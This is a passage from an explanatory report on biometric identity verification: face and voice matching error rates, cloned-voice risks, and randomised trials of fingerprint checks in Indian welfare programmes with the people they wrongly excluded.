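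Young people's faces change fastest. In one of Grother's tests, software failed to find 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys ten years after they were photographed in their early teens. It did best with people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. The software was searching among 1.6 million people, so a one-to-one check should miss fewer.

Errors caused by facial injury are harder to fix. In 2019, NIST listed injury, long-term ageing and poor images among the main causes of the remaining errors, and Grother's 2026 list still includes all three. Someone whose face has changed since their card was issued can't correct the mismatch with better lighting. They need a new card or another way to prove who they are, and getting a new card may require an identity check.

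Active liveness checks can reject people who look exactly like their photographs. In the earlier DHS round of tests, they wrongly rejected 9 percent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those aged 46 and over. Paravision, which sells a passive alternative, says DHS again found higher error rates among older users of some active systems in 2025. The tests don't show whether the cause was eyesight, unfamiliar instructions or the software.

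A blind person may be unable to see the outline their face should fill, or a written instruction to move closer. Someone with an eye injury may be unable to blink on command, a problem that has already reached the courts in India. Passive checks don't give such instructions, but they still need a well-aimed picture. None of the published error rates here is for blind users, so a vendor can do well in all of these tests without showing whether blind customers can use its product.

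### What "99.9 percent" measures

Vendors can truthfully quote accuracy figures near 99.9 percent. Idemia correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million mugshot faces in an earlier NIST test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Paravision's software had a false non-match rate of under 0.08 percent in the 2025 rally, so it recognised more than 99.9 percent of genuine faces. Idemia's figure comes from a search through police photographs, and Paravision's from a laboratory test of one step of an identity check.

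If Marmot's face matcher wrongly rejected only 0.1 percent of genuine people, it would account for roughly one in a hundred of Marmot's rejections. Three of the five products in the GSA study used face-matching algorithms that NIST had tested, and at least two of those three rejected 14.3 percent of people or more.

Buyers also confuse the two kinds of test. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) quotes GSA responding to the study's preliminary results by saying that Login.gov's vendor had one of the highest-performing algorithms in NIST's testing. That may be true, but it concerns only the face match.

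The identity verification vendor Verihubs points out that an accuracy figure means little without the false match rate used in the test, and that NIST publishes results but does not certify anyone.

Finally, the version a customer uses may not be the one that was tested. Entrust's latest Onfido algorithm ranked 178th in one NIST category in January 2026, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. The same algorithm ranked 131st on photographs from border kiosks. A bank that hasn't installed the new version gets none of the improvement.

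## Tests of voice biometrics on genuine callers

Researchers mostly test voice biometrics on stored recordings of people whose identity they already know. On the most popular collection, which consists of celebrities' voices, good software can be set to wrongly reject less than 1 percent of genuine speakers and accept less than 1 percent of impostors. On recordings of ordinary speakers in everyday settings, software of the same design rejected 30 percent of genuine speakers within a day of enrolment, at a threshold that still let through one impostor in 50. Because these tests don't follow customers ringing a bank, they can show which callers a voice check is likely to reject, but not how many callers a particular bank or agency rejects.

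### How software compares two voices

The software measures how the energy in a recording is spread across high and low frequencies from moment to moment. A neural network then turns those measurements into an *embedding*, a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on how long the caller spoke. One widely used network, ECAPA-TDNN, produces 192 numbers (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026, *VoxKnesset*). Developers train such networks on thousands of speakers to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people.

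At enrolment the bank stores one of these lists, or an average of several, as the template. On the next call the software produces a new list, *e*, and compares it with the enrolled list, *c*, usually by *cosine similarity*:

*s* = (*e* · *c*) ÷ (|*e*| × |*c*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The system accepts the caller if *s* reaches the threshold.

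*From Voiceprints to User Entities* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 0.4751 with ECAPA-TDNN. Suppose the same threshold applies to lists of three numbers instead of 192, and a customer's enrolled list is (2, 1, 2). On an ordinary day her call gives (1, 2, 2). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each list has length 3, so she scores 8 ÷ (3 × 3) = 0.89 and gets in. A month later she has a cold and a bad line, and her call gives (−1, 2, 2). The products now add up to −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, so she scores 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 and the system rejects her.

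Lowering the threshold to 0.44 would let her in, but it would also let in an impostor whose call gives (2, −2, 1), because that list scores 4 ÷ 9 too. The system uses only the score, so it would accept both callers even though they sound nothing alike.

### Why a low equal error rate can mislead

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where software rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. It is useful for ranking products, but a bank worried about fraud will choose a higher threshold and reject more genuine callers.

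Zhang and colleagues measured how many more using SMIIP-TV, a collection of recordings of 373 Mandarin speakers made over 90 days, with 118 of them recorded again about a year later. They enrolled each person from a single early recording, set a threshold that let through about 2 percent of impostors in the first few days, and then kept that threshold unchanged, as a bank might. The table compares ECAPA-TDNN with ReDimNet2, a stronger network from 2026.

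| Time since enrolment | ECAPA-TDNN: equal error rate | ECAPA-TDNN: genuine speakers rejected | ReDimNet2: equal error rate | ReDimNet2: genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 days | 9.7% | 29.8% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 60–100 days | 11.2% | 40.7% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| 365–450 days | 14.1% | 55.5% | 6.4% | 13.0% |

With the older network, the real rejection rate was three to four times the equal error rate. The newer one did far better, but after a year it still rejected twice as many genuine speakers as its equal error rate would suggest. The 2 percent allowance for impostors is also 200 times the false match rate that NIST permits for the biometrics it does accept. A bank that wanted to get near NIST's limit would have to reject many more genuine callers.

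A bank might do better than these figures for other reasons. For instance, Centrelink has callers say a set phrase three times at enrolment, which gives the software more to compare later calls with than one recording of unscripted speech would. Commercial suppliers can also tune their software to telephone calls.

Part of the decline over the year came from the fixed threshold. With ECAPA-TDNN, the average genuine score fell from 0.538 to 0.446, so by the end a typical genuine speaker scored below the threshold. The share of impostors accepted also fell, from 2.0 to 1.4 percent, so the bank could lower the threshold a little for old enrolments without admitting more impostors than at the start. That would solve only part of the problem, because the equal error rate also rose, which means genuine and impostor scores had become harder to separate.

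### Voices change

When Barclays introduced voice checks for telephone banking, it enrolled every customer automatically and let them opt out later. An executive said that each person's voice is "as unique as a fingerprint", according to ITPro's *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking*. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a review of research since 1943, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject that comparison because a speaker produces the voice afresh with every sentence, while a finger leaves much the same mark each time. Respiratory infections, dehydration, tiredness and stress alter the voice for hours or days. Puberty, menopause, medical treatment and age alter it permanently, and gender-affirming voice training changes it deliberately. The review explains why a genuine caller's score might fall, but it doesn't establish how often these changes lead to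 a rejection.

Ageing alone seems to reduce accuracy moderately. Marmor and colleagues used recordings of 393 members of Israel's parliament, with some members' recordings spanning 15 years. The best network's equal error rate rose from 2.15 to 4.58 percent over that period. Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025) collected online videos of 226 English speakers and 67 Mandarin speakers for *VoxAging*. For the network that did best on the standard celebrity test, the equal error rate rose from 2.89 to 3.87 percent over ten years in English, and from 10.5 to 13.7 percent over four years in Mandarin. Face recognition was much more accurate for the same English speakers, with an equal error rate of 1.52 percent after ten years, about half the voice network's rate at the start.

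Recognition worsened more over one year in the SMIIP-TV recordings than over 15 years in the parliamentary ones. This is probably partly because the SMIIP-TV recordings average about 3.4 seconds, while Marmor and colleagues used ten-second segments. Members of parliament also speak in the same chamber each year, whereas the SMIIP-TV speakers moved between rooms and noise levels. When Zhang and colleagues kept only recordings made in a bedroom or dormitory, with normal noise and the speaker in a normal state, first-day rejections with the older network fell from 29.8 to 16.4 percent. Rejections still rose to 29.7 percent within about three months, so changes in surroundings don't fully explain the decline. In parliament, the recording equipment may have changed as members aged, so the change in those figures may not be due to ageing alone.

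Ai and colleagues found no sign that accuracy fell most for older speakers. Over ten years, the equal error rate rose from 2.82 to 3.12 percent for people over 60 and from 2.57 to 4.24 percent for people in their forties. But the over-60 group had only ten speakers, and software had estimated everyone's age, so this is weak reassurance for a bank with many elderly telephone customers.

The difference between the sexes is based on data from more people. Over the decade, the rate rose from 4.15 to 6.77 percent for 112 women and from 3.54 to 4.09 percent for 114 men. A bank that never renews its templates could end up rejecting women noticeably more often than men.

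Several studies between 2021 and 2023 examined demographic bias in speaker recognition, and later work has paid more attention to the threshold, the score a voice must reach to be accepted. Qu, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Fair-Gate*, point out that giving each group its own best threshold can hide a gap that appears when everyone faces the same one, as bank customers do. They tested their own system on recordings of 1,251 celebrities with a shared threshold. It rejected 0.96 percent of genuine comparisons for men and 1.07 percent for women, and accepted 3.80 percent of impostors among men and 4.49 percent among women. On those recordings, women were disadvantaged mainly by being easier to impersonate. Without the training step that penalises unequal performance between the sexes, the system accepted more impostors, 4.54 percent among men and 5.60 percent among women, while false rejections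 hardly differed.

Evidence on illness and speech impairment is thinner. Zhang and colleagues replayed recordings in order and counted how often software using an older or a newer network mistook a returning speaker for a new one. When the speaker was, for example, sleepy, hoarse, eating or exercising, this happened in 6.8 percent of cases with the older network and 1.1 percent with the newer one. When the main difference was that a month or more had passed, the rates were 1.2 and 0.2 percent, so both networks made the mistake about five times as often when the speaker's condition or activity changed. This comparison is rough. The older network's rate was even higher, 18 percent, when the time of day changed, which suggests that the recordings differed in other ways too.

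The best recent figures on *dysarthria*, a group of disorders that weaken or disrupt control of the muscles used in speech, come from *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). It reports equal error rates of about 30 to 33 percent both for speakers with dysarthria and for unimpaired speakers in the same collection. The software did so badly on both groups that the test can't show whether impairment makes things worse. Someone whose speech varies a lot from day to day has good reason to expect trouble, but this test gives no basis for estimating how much.

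Updating the stored template is the obvious remedy for a changing voice. Zhang and colleagues tried averaging each new call into the template, but only if the call scored well above the ordinary threshold. In a test with synthetic speakers and simulated changes of room and device, this cut the share of returning speakers mistaken for new ones from 2.0 to 0.94 percent. Without the extra margin, an impostor who got through could shift the template towards their own voice, and the next fraudulent call would score higher. But the margin also means that the method doesn't help customers whose scores are already low. They have to enrol again, which requires proving their identity some other way.

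### The call matters as much as the caller

*OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems on 9.15 million comparisons covering 11 conditions, including short phrases, distance from the microphone and background speech. The best system had an average equal error rate of 9.96 percent across the 11 conditions. Developers had reported a rate of 0.14 percent for the same type of network on the standard celebrity test.

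The table gives equal error rates averaged over the systems in each test. The fear result comes from Kamel and colleagues and the others from Shangguan and colleagues.

| What changes | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase length, celebrity recordings | 3 seconds: 4.7% | Half a second: 31.2% |
| Phrase length, Chinese celebrity recordings | 3 seconds: 15.6% | Half a second: 36.1% |
| Other people talking, first set of recordings | Light overlap: 4.8% | Heavy overlap: 17.6% |
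| Other people talking, second set of recordings | Light overlap: 14.8% | Heavy overlap: 30.0% |
| Fear, after enrolling in a neutral voice | Neutral call: 8.3% | Fearful call: 25.6% |

Phrase length is the easiest of these for a bank to control. Lengthening the phrase from half a second to three seconds removed more than half of the errors on one collection and most of them on the other. A set phrase of a few seconds is therefore a sensible choice, and a system that recognises people from a quick "yes" is likely to make many more errors.

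The systems had an average equal error rate of 24.8 percent on accent and dialect, and even the strongest had rates of 20 to 22 percent. Only a change in the type of speech, such as from an interview to a performance, was harder. The accent and dialect average combines a collection of accented English with one of Chinese dialects, and Shangguan and colleagues warn that such collections differ in more than accent. Training data clearly play some part, since one system trained on the Chinese collection had a rate of 12.0 percent there and 28.9 percent on the accented English.

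*SVeritas* (Baali, 2025), a benchmark that tests systems under realistic and artificial stress, found that they performed substantially worse when the two recordings being compared were in different languages. A bilingual customer who enrolled in one language and calls in another may have this problem without realising it.

Telephone lines carry a narrower range of frequencies than a good microphone picks up, and a *codec*, the software that compresses speech for transmission, removes more detail. In *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations*, Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues (2025) tested four networks, and all of them got worse when conditions didn't match. In the tests by Shangguan and colleagues, a change of channel or device was among the six hardest conditions, with an average rate between 15 and 18 percent. Customers make such a change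 when they enrol on a landline and later call from a mobile.

Fear is the most worrying row in the table, because someone who calls about a frozen account may well be frightened, and probably wasn't when they enrolled. The rate was 25.6 percent when speakers enrolled calmly and called in fear, but improved to 19.1 percent when they were fearful both times, so some of the difficulty seems to come from the mismatch. I would not apply the absolute numbers to a bank, though.

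The speakers were actors performing emotions. The average covers 12 networks, five of which were not trained to tell speakers apart. Kamel and colleagues also caution that they could not fully verify how the comparisons were matched.

A caller may be both frightened and on a noisy street. For the seven networks trained on speakers, Kamel and colleagues measured the error rate with emotion and noise combined, and compared it with the rate expected from adding their separate effects. On average the combined rate was only 0.9 percentage points higher than expected, but in the worst setting it was 13.9 points higher. A supplier that tests each problem separately can therefore miss a combination in which the system fails badly.

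The choice of supplier matters for voice recognition, as it does for face recognition. Of two systems with the same basic design, the one trained on celebrity recordings had an equal error rate of 6.5 percent on noisy, echoing recordings, and the one trained on Chinese speakers had a rate of 23.5 percent. Equal error rates also make every system in these comparisons look better than it would in use, because the tester in effect picks a new threshold for each condition. A bank doesn't know that a caller is frightened or has changed phones, so it applies the threshold it already has.

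### Cloned voices squeeze the honest caller

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that it was "crazy" for financial institutions to still accept a voiceprint as authentication. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, as quoted in Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). Journalists had already used cloned voices to get past banks' voice checks in 2023, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. Those cases show that a clone can pass some systems, but not what share of attempts succeed or how current products would perform.

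Raising the threshold is a poor defence against cloned voices for a bank that wants to keep its voice check. A good clone scores in the same range as the customer, so a threshold high enough to stop it will also stop many customers. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the average genuine speaker scored 0.538 on the first day with the older network. Raising the threshold from 0.475 to that level would have increased rejections of genuine speakers from 30 percent to about 50 percent, assuming that scores were spread evenly around the average.

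The other response is to add a detector that checks for signs of synthetic speech, regardless of whose voice it resembles. This makes more sense, but the detector will sometimes flag a real person. Suppose it wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine callers, independently of the voice match. With the newer network, the share of genuine callers rejected would rise from 5.2 to 9.9 percent on the first day (1 − 0.948 × 0.95) and from 13.0 to 17.3 percent after a year.

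The 5 percent is an assumption. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), who work for a company that sells fraud detection, give no false alarm rate in *The voice fraud threat to banking*. They do acknowledge that detectors that perform well in the laboratory often lose accuracy on real calls because of background noise, compression and distortion. These problems also lower match scores, so the two checks will tend to fail the same callers. That overlap reduces the total number of people affected, but leaves those with bad lines facing both problems.

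Most alarms would also be false. Goldstein and Sattar cite data from around 2024 in which about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. Even if all of those calls were fraudulent, and a detector caught 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest calls, about 98 percent of the callers it flagged would be honest.

People who speak through a synthesiser are even worse off. Their speech really is synthetic, so a detector that flags them is working correctly, and neither a clearer phone line nor a second attempt will help. HSBC advises them not to enrol, which avoids this failure, but they still need another way to verify their identity.

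Defenders of voice biometrics mostly accept that a voice can't be the only proof. Benda (2026), in *Testimony of Paul Benda*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association that hearing someone can no longer count as proof of identity, and that no single deepfake detector will solve the problem. The association proposes combining independent signals, such as the customer's device and behaviour, with confirmation through a separate channel and human review. Goldstein and Sattar likewise recommend using the voice alongside behaviour and transaction details.

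This answers Altman's objection if a cloned voice can't open an account by itself. Whether it helps honest callers depends on how the bank combines the signals. If a familiar phone and normal behaviour can make up for a poor voice score, a customer with a cold can still get through. If the caller has to pass every check, each new check adds rejections, as with the chain of document and face checks. "Layered" security can mean either design, so a bank that advertises it should say which one it uses.

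### Who still uses voice checks

Despite Altman's warning, AIB, HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Services Australia (for Centrelink callers) still offer voice identification, according to their customer pages. Bank of Ireland announced in 2024 that it would add voice biometrics as part of an investment of more than €34 million in its phone and customer systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. The announcement doesn't establish whether the bank's callers use voice biometrics now.

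Amazon stopped taking new customers for Amazon Connect Voice ID, its voice biometrics product for call centres, in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Amazon referred its customers to Pindrop, another voice security company, so its exit is weak evidence that call centres are giving up on voice biometrics. One consultant blamed the exit on Amazon's lack of expertise and investment.

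Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026), a notice dated 12 August to customers of its call-centre software, gave 15 September as the general release date for its voice biometrics product. In a second notice a day later, Microsoft instead promised a public preview on 31 August. The product lets a call centre add one-time passwords and security questions to the voice match but doesn't require them, so each bank or agency that buys it will decide whether a voice alone is enough to get in and what happens to a genuine caller whose voice is not accepted.

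## Field experiments with biometric checks in Indian welfare

Laboratory tests count failed matches but don't measure what people lose as a result. Researchers could measure that loss in the Indian state of Jharkhand because in 2016 it randomised the order in which 132 sub-districts began requiring fingerprints for subsidised food. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million people entitled to food lost it at some point during the reforms. They mostly blame how the state managed the change rather than the fingerprint checks themselves. Other economists who had studied the same shops agree that people were harmed but doubt that corruption fell.

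### How a ration shop checks a fingerprint

India's Public Distribution System sells rice and wheat to poor households at 80 to 90 percent below the market price. A ration card entitles a household to 5 kg of grain per member per month from a licensed dealer. Some dealers instead sell the grain on the open market for far more. *Leakage* is the difference between what the government sends to the shops and what households receive.

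Before the reform, anyone listed on the card could collect the food by showing it. Neighbours sometimes collected for each other, and dealers wrote each sale in a ledger that officials rarely audited. The new system used a point-of-sale machine, which Muralidharan and colleagues describe in a 2020 working paper of the same title, revised in 2021, the source of most figures here. In most shops it worked as follows:

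1. The dealer enters the ration card number.
2. The machine lists the household members who have linked a number from Aadhaar, the national identity system, to the card.
3. The dealer selects the person present, who puts a finger on the scanner, and the machine checks the print against the central Aadhaar database.
4. After three failures, the person can ask for a one-time password by text message.

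A household that had never linked an Aadhaar number could not get past the second step, because the dealer had no name to select. The text message was little help either, because few ration households had a dependable phone number correctly linked to Aadhaar (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022, *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*). Rural Jharkhand had only 40 phone connections per 100 people, the lowest rate among 19 major states. In practice, dealers had no manual override.

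### What the fingerprint check did by itself

The state introduced the machines early in 87 sub-districts and late in the other 45. The researchers chose the ten study districts at random from 17, so the results represent 15.1 million people. They sampled three shops in each sub-district and ten households per shop. They asked what each household had received between January and March 2017 and compared the answers with government records of the goods sent out. By then, 91 percent of households in the early areas said their dealer was using the machine, compared with 6 percent in the late areas.

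| Per household per month | Late areas, mostly without the check | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Value of goods sent to the shop | Rs 579 | Up Rs 12 |
| Value the household received | Rs 463 | No clear change (down Rs 1.2) |
| Leakage | Rs 116 | No clear change (up Rs 14) |
| Cost of collecting the goods | Rs 41 | Up Rs 7, or 17% |
| Wasted trips to the shop | 0.13 | Doubled to 0.26 |
| Share of households receiving nothing | 15% | Up 2.4 percentage points |

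Leakage was unlikely to fall because the state kept sending each shop enough food for all its households, whatever the machine recorded. The cost of collecting food rose partly because of the wasted trips. Households also seem to have lost some freedom to send whoever could most easily miss work.

The check caused no apparent fall in the average value households received, but it harmed the 23 percent that had no Aadhaar number linked to their card at the start. These households tended to be poorer and less educated. The value they received fell by Rs 49 a month, about an eighth, and their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points.

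The 10-point result is solid, but the 2.4-point rise for all households is much less certain (p < 0.1). Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 5 points. Muralidharan and colleagues use the 2.4-point figure to estimate that the check cut off nearly 300,000 people, but the interval is consistent with any number from none to about 630,000.

A 10-point rise among 23 percent of households adds 2.3 points overall, which is almost the whole effect. Missing links therefore explain the exclusion better than worn fingerprints do. However, households with a linked number also became 2.3 points more likely to receive nothing. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but failed fingerprints could still have caused some lockouts.

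### Real households behind "fake" cards

Fingerprint checks are good at exposing *ghosts*, meaning cards in the names of people who don't exist, but Jharkhand had few of them. The researchers located 97 percent of the households in their sample, confirmed that 1.5 percent were ghosts, and could not determine whether the remaining 1.5 percent existed. Among households that never collected their food, only 1 percent said they didn't need the food. The rest had tried and failed, or had not tried because they expected to fail.

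The state nevertheless treated a missing link as a sign of fraud. Between October 2016 and May 2018 it cancelled 144,161 ration cards in the study districts, 6 percent of the total. It cancelled 36 percent of unlinked cards but only 2 percent of linked ones. It listed the removal of "fake ration cards" among its achievements. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that 213 of the 3,901 cards in the researchers' sample had been cancelled, of which 26 were fake and 187 (88 percent) belonged to real households.

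That is close to the 85 percent of wrong flags in the earlier illustration, and for the same reason. Ghosts were rare, though they were more common among unlinked cards. The cancellations were not part of the randomised trial, so these figures show who lost their cards but do not isolate the effect of the fingerprint check. Some real households may also have been ineligible, but Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, who have long studied the food programme, think few were, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify.

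They add that the state did not tell the households that their cards had been cancelled, or why. One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who died in September 2017. Activists and neighbours blamed hunger, while the government blamed malaria. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the card because the family had not linked it to Aadhaar.

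### Reconciling the grain

In July 2017 the state began a second phase, *reconciliation*, in which it used the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have and subtracted that amount from the shop's next delivery. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of a dealer who hands out 85 percent of his grain each month. After eight months the records show a surplus of 120 percent of a month's supply, so the state sends nothing. Customers notice no change if the dealer still has the surplus, but they may get no grain if he has already sold it.

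Reconciliation started everywhere at once, so the researchers could not compare areas with and without it. Instead, they compared outcomes from July to October with the trend from January to June. To check for other causes, they also looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. The early areas had eleven months of records when reconciliation began, and the late areas had two.

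| First month of reconciliation | Early areas | Late areas |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock according to the records | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
| Fall in value sent, per ration card | Rs 182 (37%) | Rs 92 (19%) |
| Fall in leakage, per card | Rs 121 | Rs 72 |
| Fall in value households received, per card | Rs 62 | Rs 20 |
| Rise in share of households receiving nothing | 13 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |

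Dealers bore most of the loss in the first month, but passed a good part of it on to their customers. Among the 15.1 million people whom the study represents, an estimated 1.2 to 1.7 million more than usual received no food that July. The range depends on whether the seven unsampled districts resembled the early or the late areas. Some customers also gave their fingerprint for more grain than they took home, which the check could not detect because it confirmed only who the customer was.

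Dealers and customers complained, the state granted exemptions, and it suspended the policy after four months. It tried again in August 2018, after the period covered by the study's data.

### Did corruption fall?

Both groups of economists agree that the fingerprint check alone brought "pain without gain", as Drèze and colleagues had put it in their 2017 study, but they disagree about reconciliation. Drèze and colleagues argued that the state had briefly recovered grain that dealers had already stolen, while greatly harming cardholders, and had not shown that it could prevent future theft. Drèze told The Wire that calling this a success was like shooting at a car's tyres and "counting the reduced traffic as a bonus". He and his colleagues also complained that articles and tweets about the experiment reported lower leakage without mentioning that the policy had collapsed, and gave the impression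 that the lower leakage was a finding of the randomised trial.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, accepted that they should have said which results came from the trial, but defended the finding itself. Leakage of rice and wheat dropped abruptly in the month reconciliation began, while leakage of the other goods did not. The drop was also larger in the areas randomly assigned to start early, as expected if their longer records caused it. They added that dealers in early areas expected the bribe for a new shop licence to be 72 percent lower, which suggests they thought a licence would soon be worth less. That result deserves less weight because only about a third of the sampled dealers answered the question.

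In their final reply, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) said they did not object to non-experimental evidence. Their main objection was that nobody had shown a *sustained* reduction.

The evidence that leakage fell in July 2017 is convincing, and nobody in the exchange offered another explanation for the fall. But the trend Muralidharan and colleagues fitted implies that by the fourth month leakage in the early areas was about Rs 32 per card higher than it would otherwise have been, while households were still receiving about Rs 23 less. By then the state was hardly enforcing the policy, so we can't tell from these figures what steady enforcement would have achieved.

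### Was the transition to blame?

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that most of the harm was avoidable. For reconciliation, they estimate what would have happened if the state had ignored dealers' old stock. The state had randomised which shops got machines early, which in effect also randomised how much old stock the records showed. The researchers used that difference to project the results for a shop starting with zero recorded stock, and found that leakage would have fallen by 77 percent with no loss to households.

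Drèze and colleagues call this projection very speculative. Random assignment makes it better than a guess, but it assumes that nine extra months with the machine made a difference only by changing the recorded stock. Dealers in the early areas may also have had time to learn to get round the machine or strike different bargains with their customers. It is reasonable to believe that the backlog caused much of the harm, but the 77 percent figure is less reliable.

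The researchers blame the exclusions caused by the fingerprint check on the speed of the rollout and, above all, the lack of an override. Poor phone signal doesn't explain the exclusions, since the effects were no worse where the signal was weak. Unlinked households lost food for an administrative reason that a dealer who knew the family could have resolved on the spot. But no area in the experiment had a working override, so the trial could not measure how many lockouts one would have prevented. The support for the claim that an override would have helped comes from Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state.

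### The Andhra Pradesh smartcards

Andhra Pradesh launched biometric smartcards in 2006 for two cash programmes, according to J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*. One guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year, and the other pays pensions to poor people who are elderly, widowed or disabled. Workers used to travel to a post office for their wages. With the smartcards, locally hired bank staff checked fingerprints and paid people in their own village.

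In the experiment reported by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, the state randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts, home to 19 million people, received the system. The 2014 working paper gives these effects after two years:

| Outcome | Work programme | Pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in leakage | 10.8 percentage points (35%) | 2.9 percentage points (48%) |
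| Rise in household income from the programme | 24% | 5% |
| Share preferring the new system, among those who had used it | 90% | 93% |

Government spending did not change, so the money that stopped leaking reached its intended recipients. Workers were paid ten days sooner. Access also widened, as the share of households that had done paid work under the programme rose by 7.4 percentage points from 42 percent. The researchers found no sign that poor or vulnerable groups had lost out.

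People whose fingerprints or cards failed could still be paid if staff took a fingerprint on paper or a trusted local official vouched for them. Even after two years, only about half of payments used the smartcards. In the Jharkhand paper, Muralidharan and colleagues attribute this to the state's wish to give poor people time to enrol. In 2014, however, they had written that senior policymakers wanted to reach 100 percent but that logistical, administrative and political difficulties prevented it. The slow rollout that protected people may therefore have been partly unintended.

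The fall in leakage came entirely from recipients who had smartcards, according to a breakdown that was not itself randomised. Continuing to pay people the old way kept honest recipients in the system, but it also let some of the old theft continue. A government makes the same trade-off when it allows overrides. In Jharkhand, dealers could have abused an override by claiming to use it for customers who never came.

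The two states differed in many ways besides overrides. Andhra Pradesh paid cash, brought the service closer to people's homes, and set out to improve their experience, while Jharkhand's aim was to save money. Andhra Pradesh also had more of the fraud that fingerprint checks can stop, including wages claimed in the names of people who had neither worked nor been paid. A comparison of two states can't separate the effects of these differences.

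Food shops in Krishna, a district of Andhra Pradesh, are a closer comparison. They used Aadhaar checks with several kinds of override. A 2019 study by Aadil and colleagues, cited by Muralidharan and colleagues, found few reports that the checks had excluded anyone, although Singh and Chhatre's counts show that authentication did fail in the state's shops. The Krishna study had no randomised control group, but it fits the view that people need not be locked out when a check fails.

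India has continued to extend the checks. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication of 800M ration beneficiaries underway* describes a 2025 exercise that lets migrant workers confirm their identity at a nearby ration shop instead of returning to where they registered. This doesn't help anyone whose fingerprints fail the check.

### What carries over to selfies and phone calls

The numbers from Jharkhand don't apply to selfie and voice checks at American benefit agencies or British banks. Those checks have different error rates, and the people who face them are much more likely to have a phone. In Jharkhand the main suspect was the ration dealer, and very few cards were fake. A bank or an online benefit agency faces strangers who can try thousands of stolen identities from another country, so a strict check may prevent far more fraud there than it did in the ration shops.

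Most of the exclusion that the Jharkhand trial could demonstrate came from missing records rather than failed fingerprint matches. Missing information can also lock out an applicant whose new address isn't in a data company's files, or a caller like Mr V with no mobile number for the passcode. A better matching algorithm wouldn't help any of these people. Jharkhand's text-message fallback also failed many of the people who needed it, because it required another link to Aadhaar that they didn't have.

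Institutions can also mistake lockouts for savings, as a bank does when it counts every abandoned payment as prevented fraud. Jharkhand's officials often cited reduced grain shipments as proof of less theft, and only the household survey showed how much of the reduction was food that people had stopped receiving. Barnwal (2019), reviewed by Muralidharan and colleagues, used a natural experiment with India's cooking-gas subsidy and found that paying it through authenticated accounts cut diversion to the black market by 15 to 19 percent. The study had no matching household survey, so some of the savings may have come from genuine customers who lost the subsidy.

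Biometric checks can also help the people they identify. In an experiment with tuberculosis clinics, Bossuroy, Delavallade and Pons (2019) found that tracking visits by fingerprint helped patients keep to their treatment and reduced misreporting in the clinics' records. The clinics used the check to find patients who had missed a visit, rather than to decide whom to turn away, as a bank does.

Staff incentives matter in any of these settings. Drèze and colleagues describe a hypothetical widow, Olasi, whose rough fingerprints never scan. Before reconciliation, her dealer gave her rice anyway because he lost nothing by it. Once the state deducted unrecorded rice from his next delivery, he would have had to bear the loss himself. A call-centre agent who is held responsible for every fraud they let through, but not for customers they turn away, has a similar reason to refuse.

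The village override is harder to copy over the phone. A local official in Andhra Pradesh could vouch for a pensioner whom they had known for years, but a phone agent has never met the caller, and a cloned voice can sound as convincing as a real one. Banks and agencies need other evidence of identity, such as a visit to a branch or a letter to a known address.

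## Records of benefits and bank accounts wrongly blocked

In Jharkhand, researchers visited households to find out who had lost their food rations. Agencies that stop payments in bulk have seldom checked as thoroughly, but auditors and legislators have made a few of them count the people wrongly cut off. In both California and Britain, more than half of the people whose benefits stopped were entitled to them. Much less is recorded about how long people waited. Official estimates of the fraud prevented in California range from $7 billion to $120 billion.

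The British figures in the table come from the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an audit for Parliament. The Californian figures come from the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a review for the state legislature. Michigan's figures come from the unemployment agency's later review of its own automated decisions.

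| | Michigan, 2013–15 | California, from December 2020 | Britain, August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software issued findings of fraud | A consultant's fraud screening | Travel records suggesting emigration |
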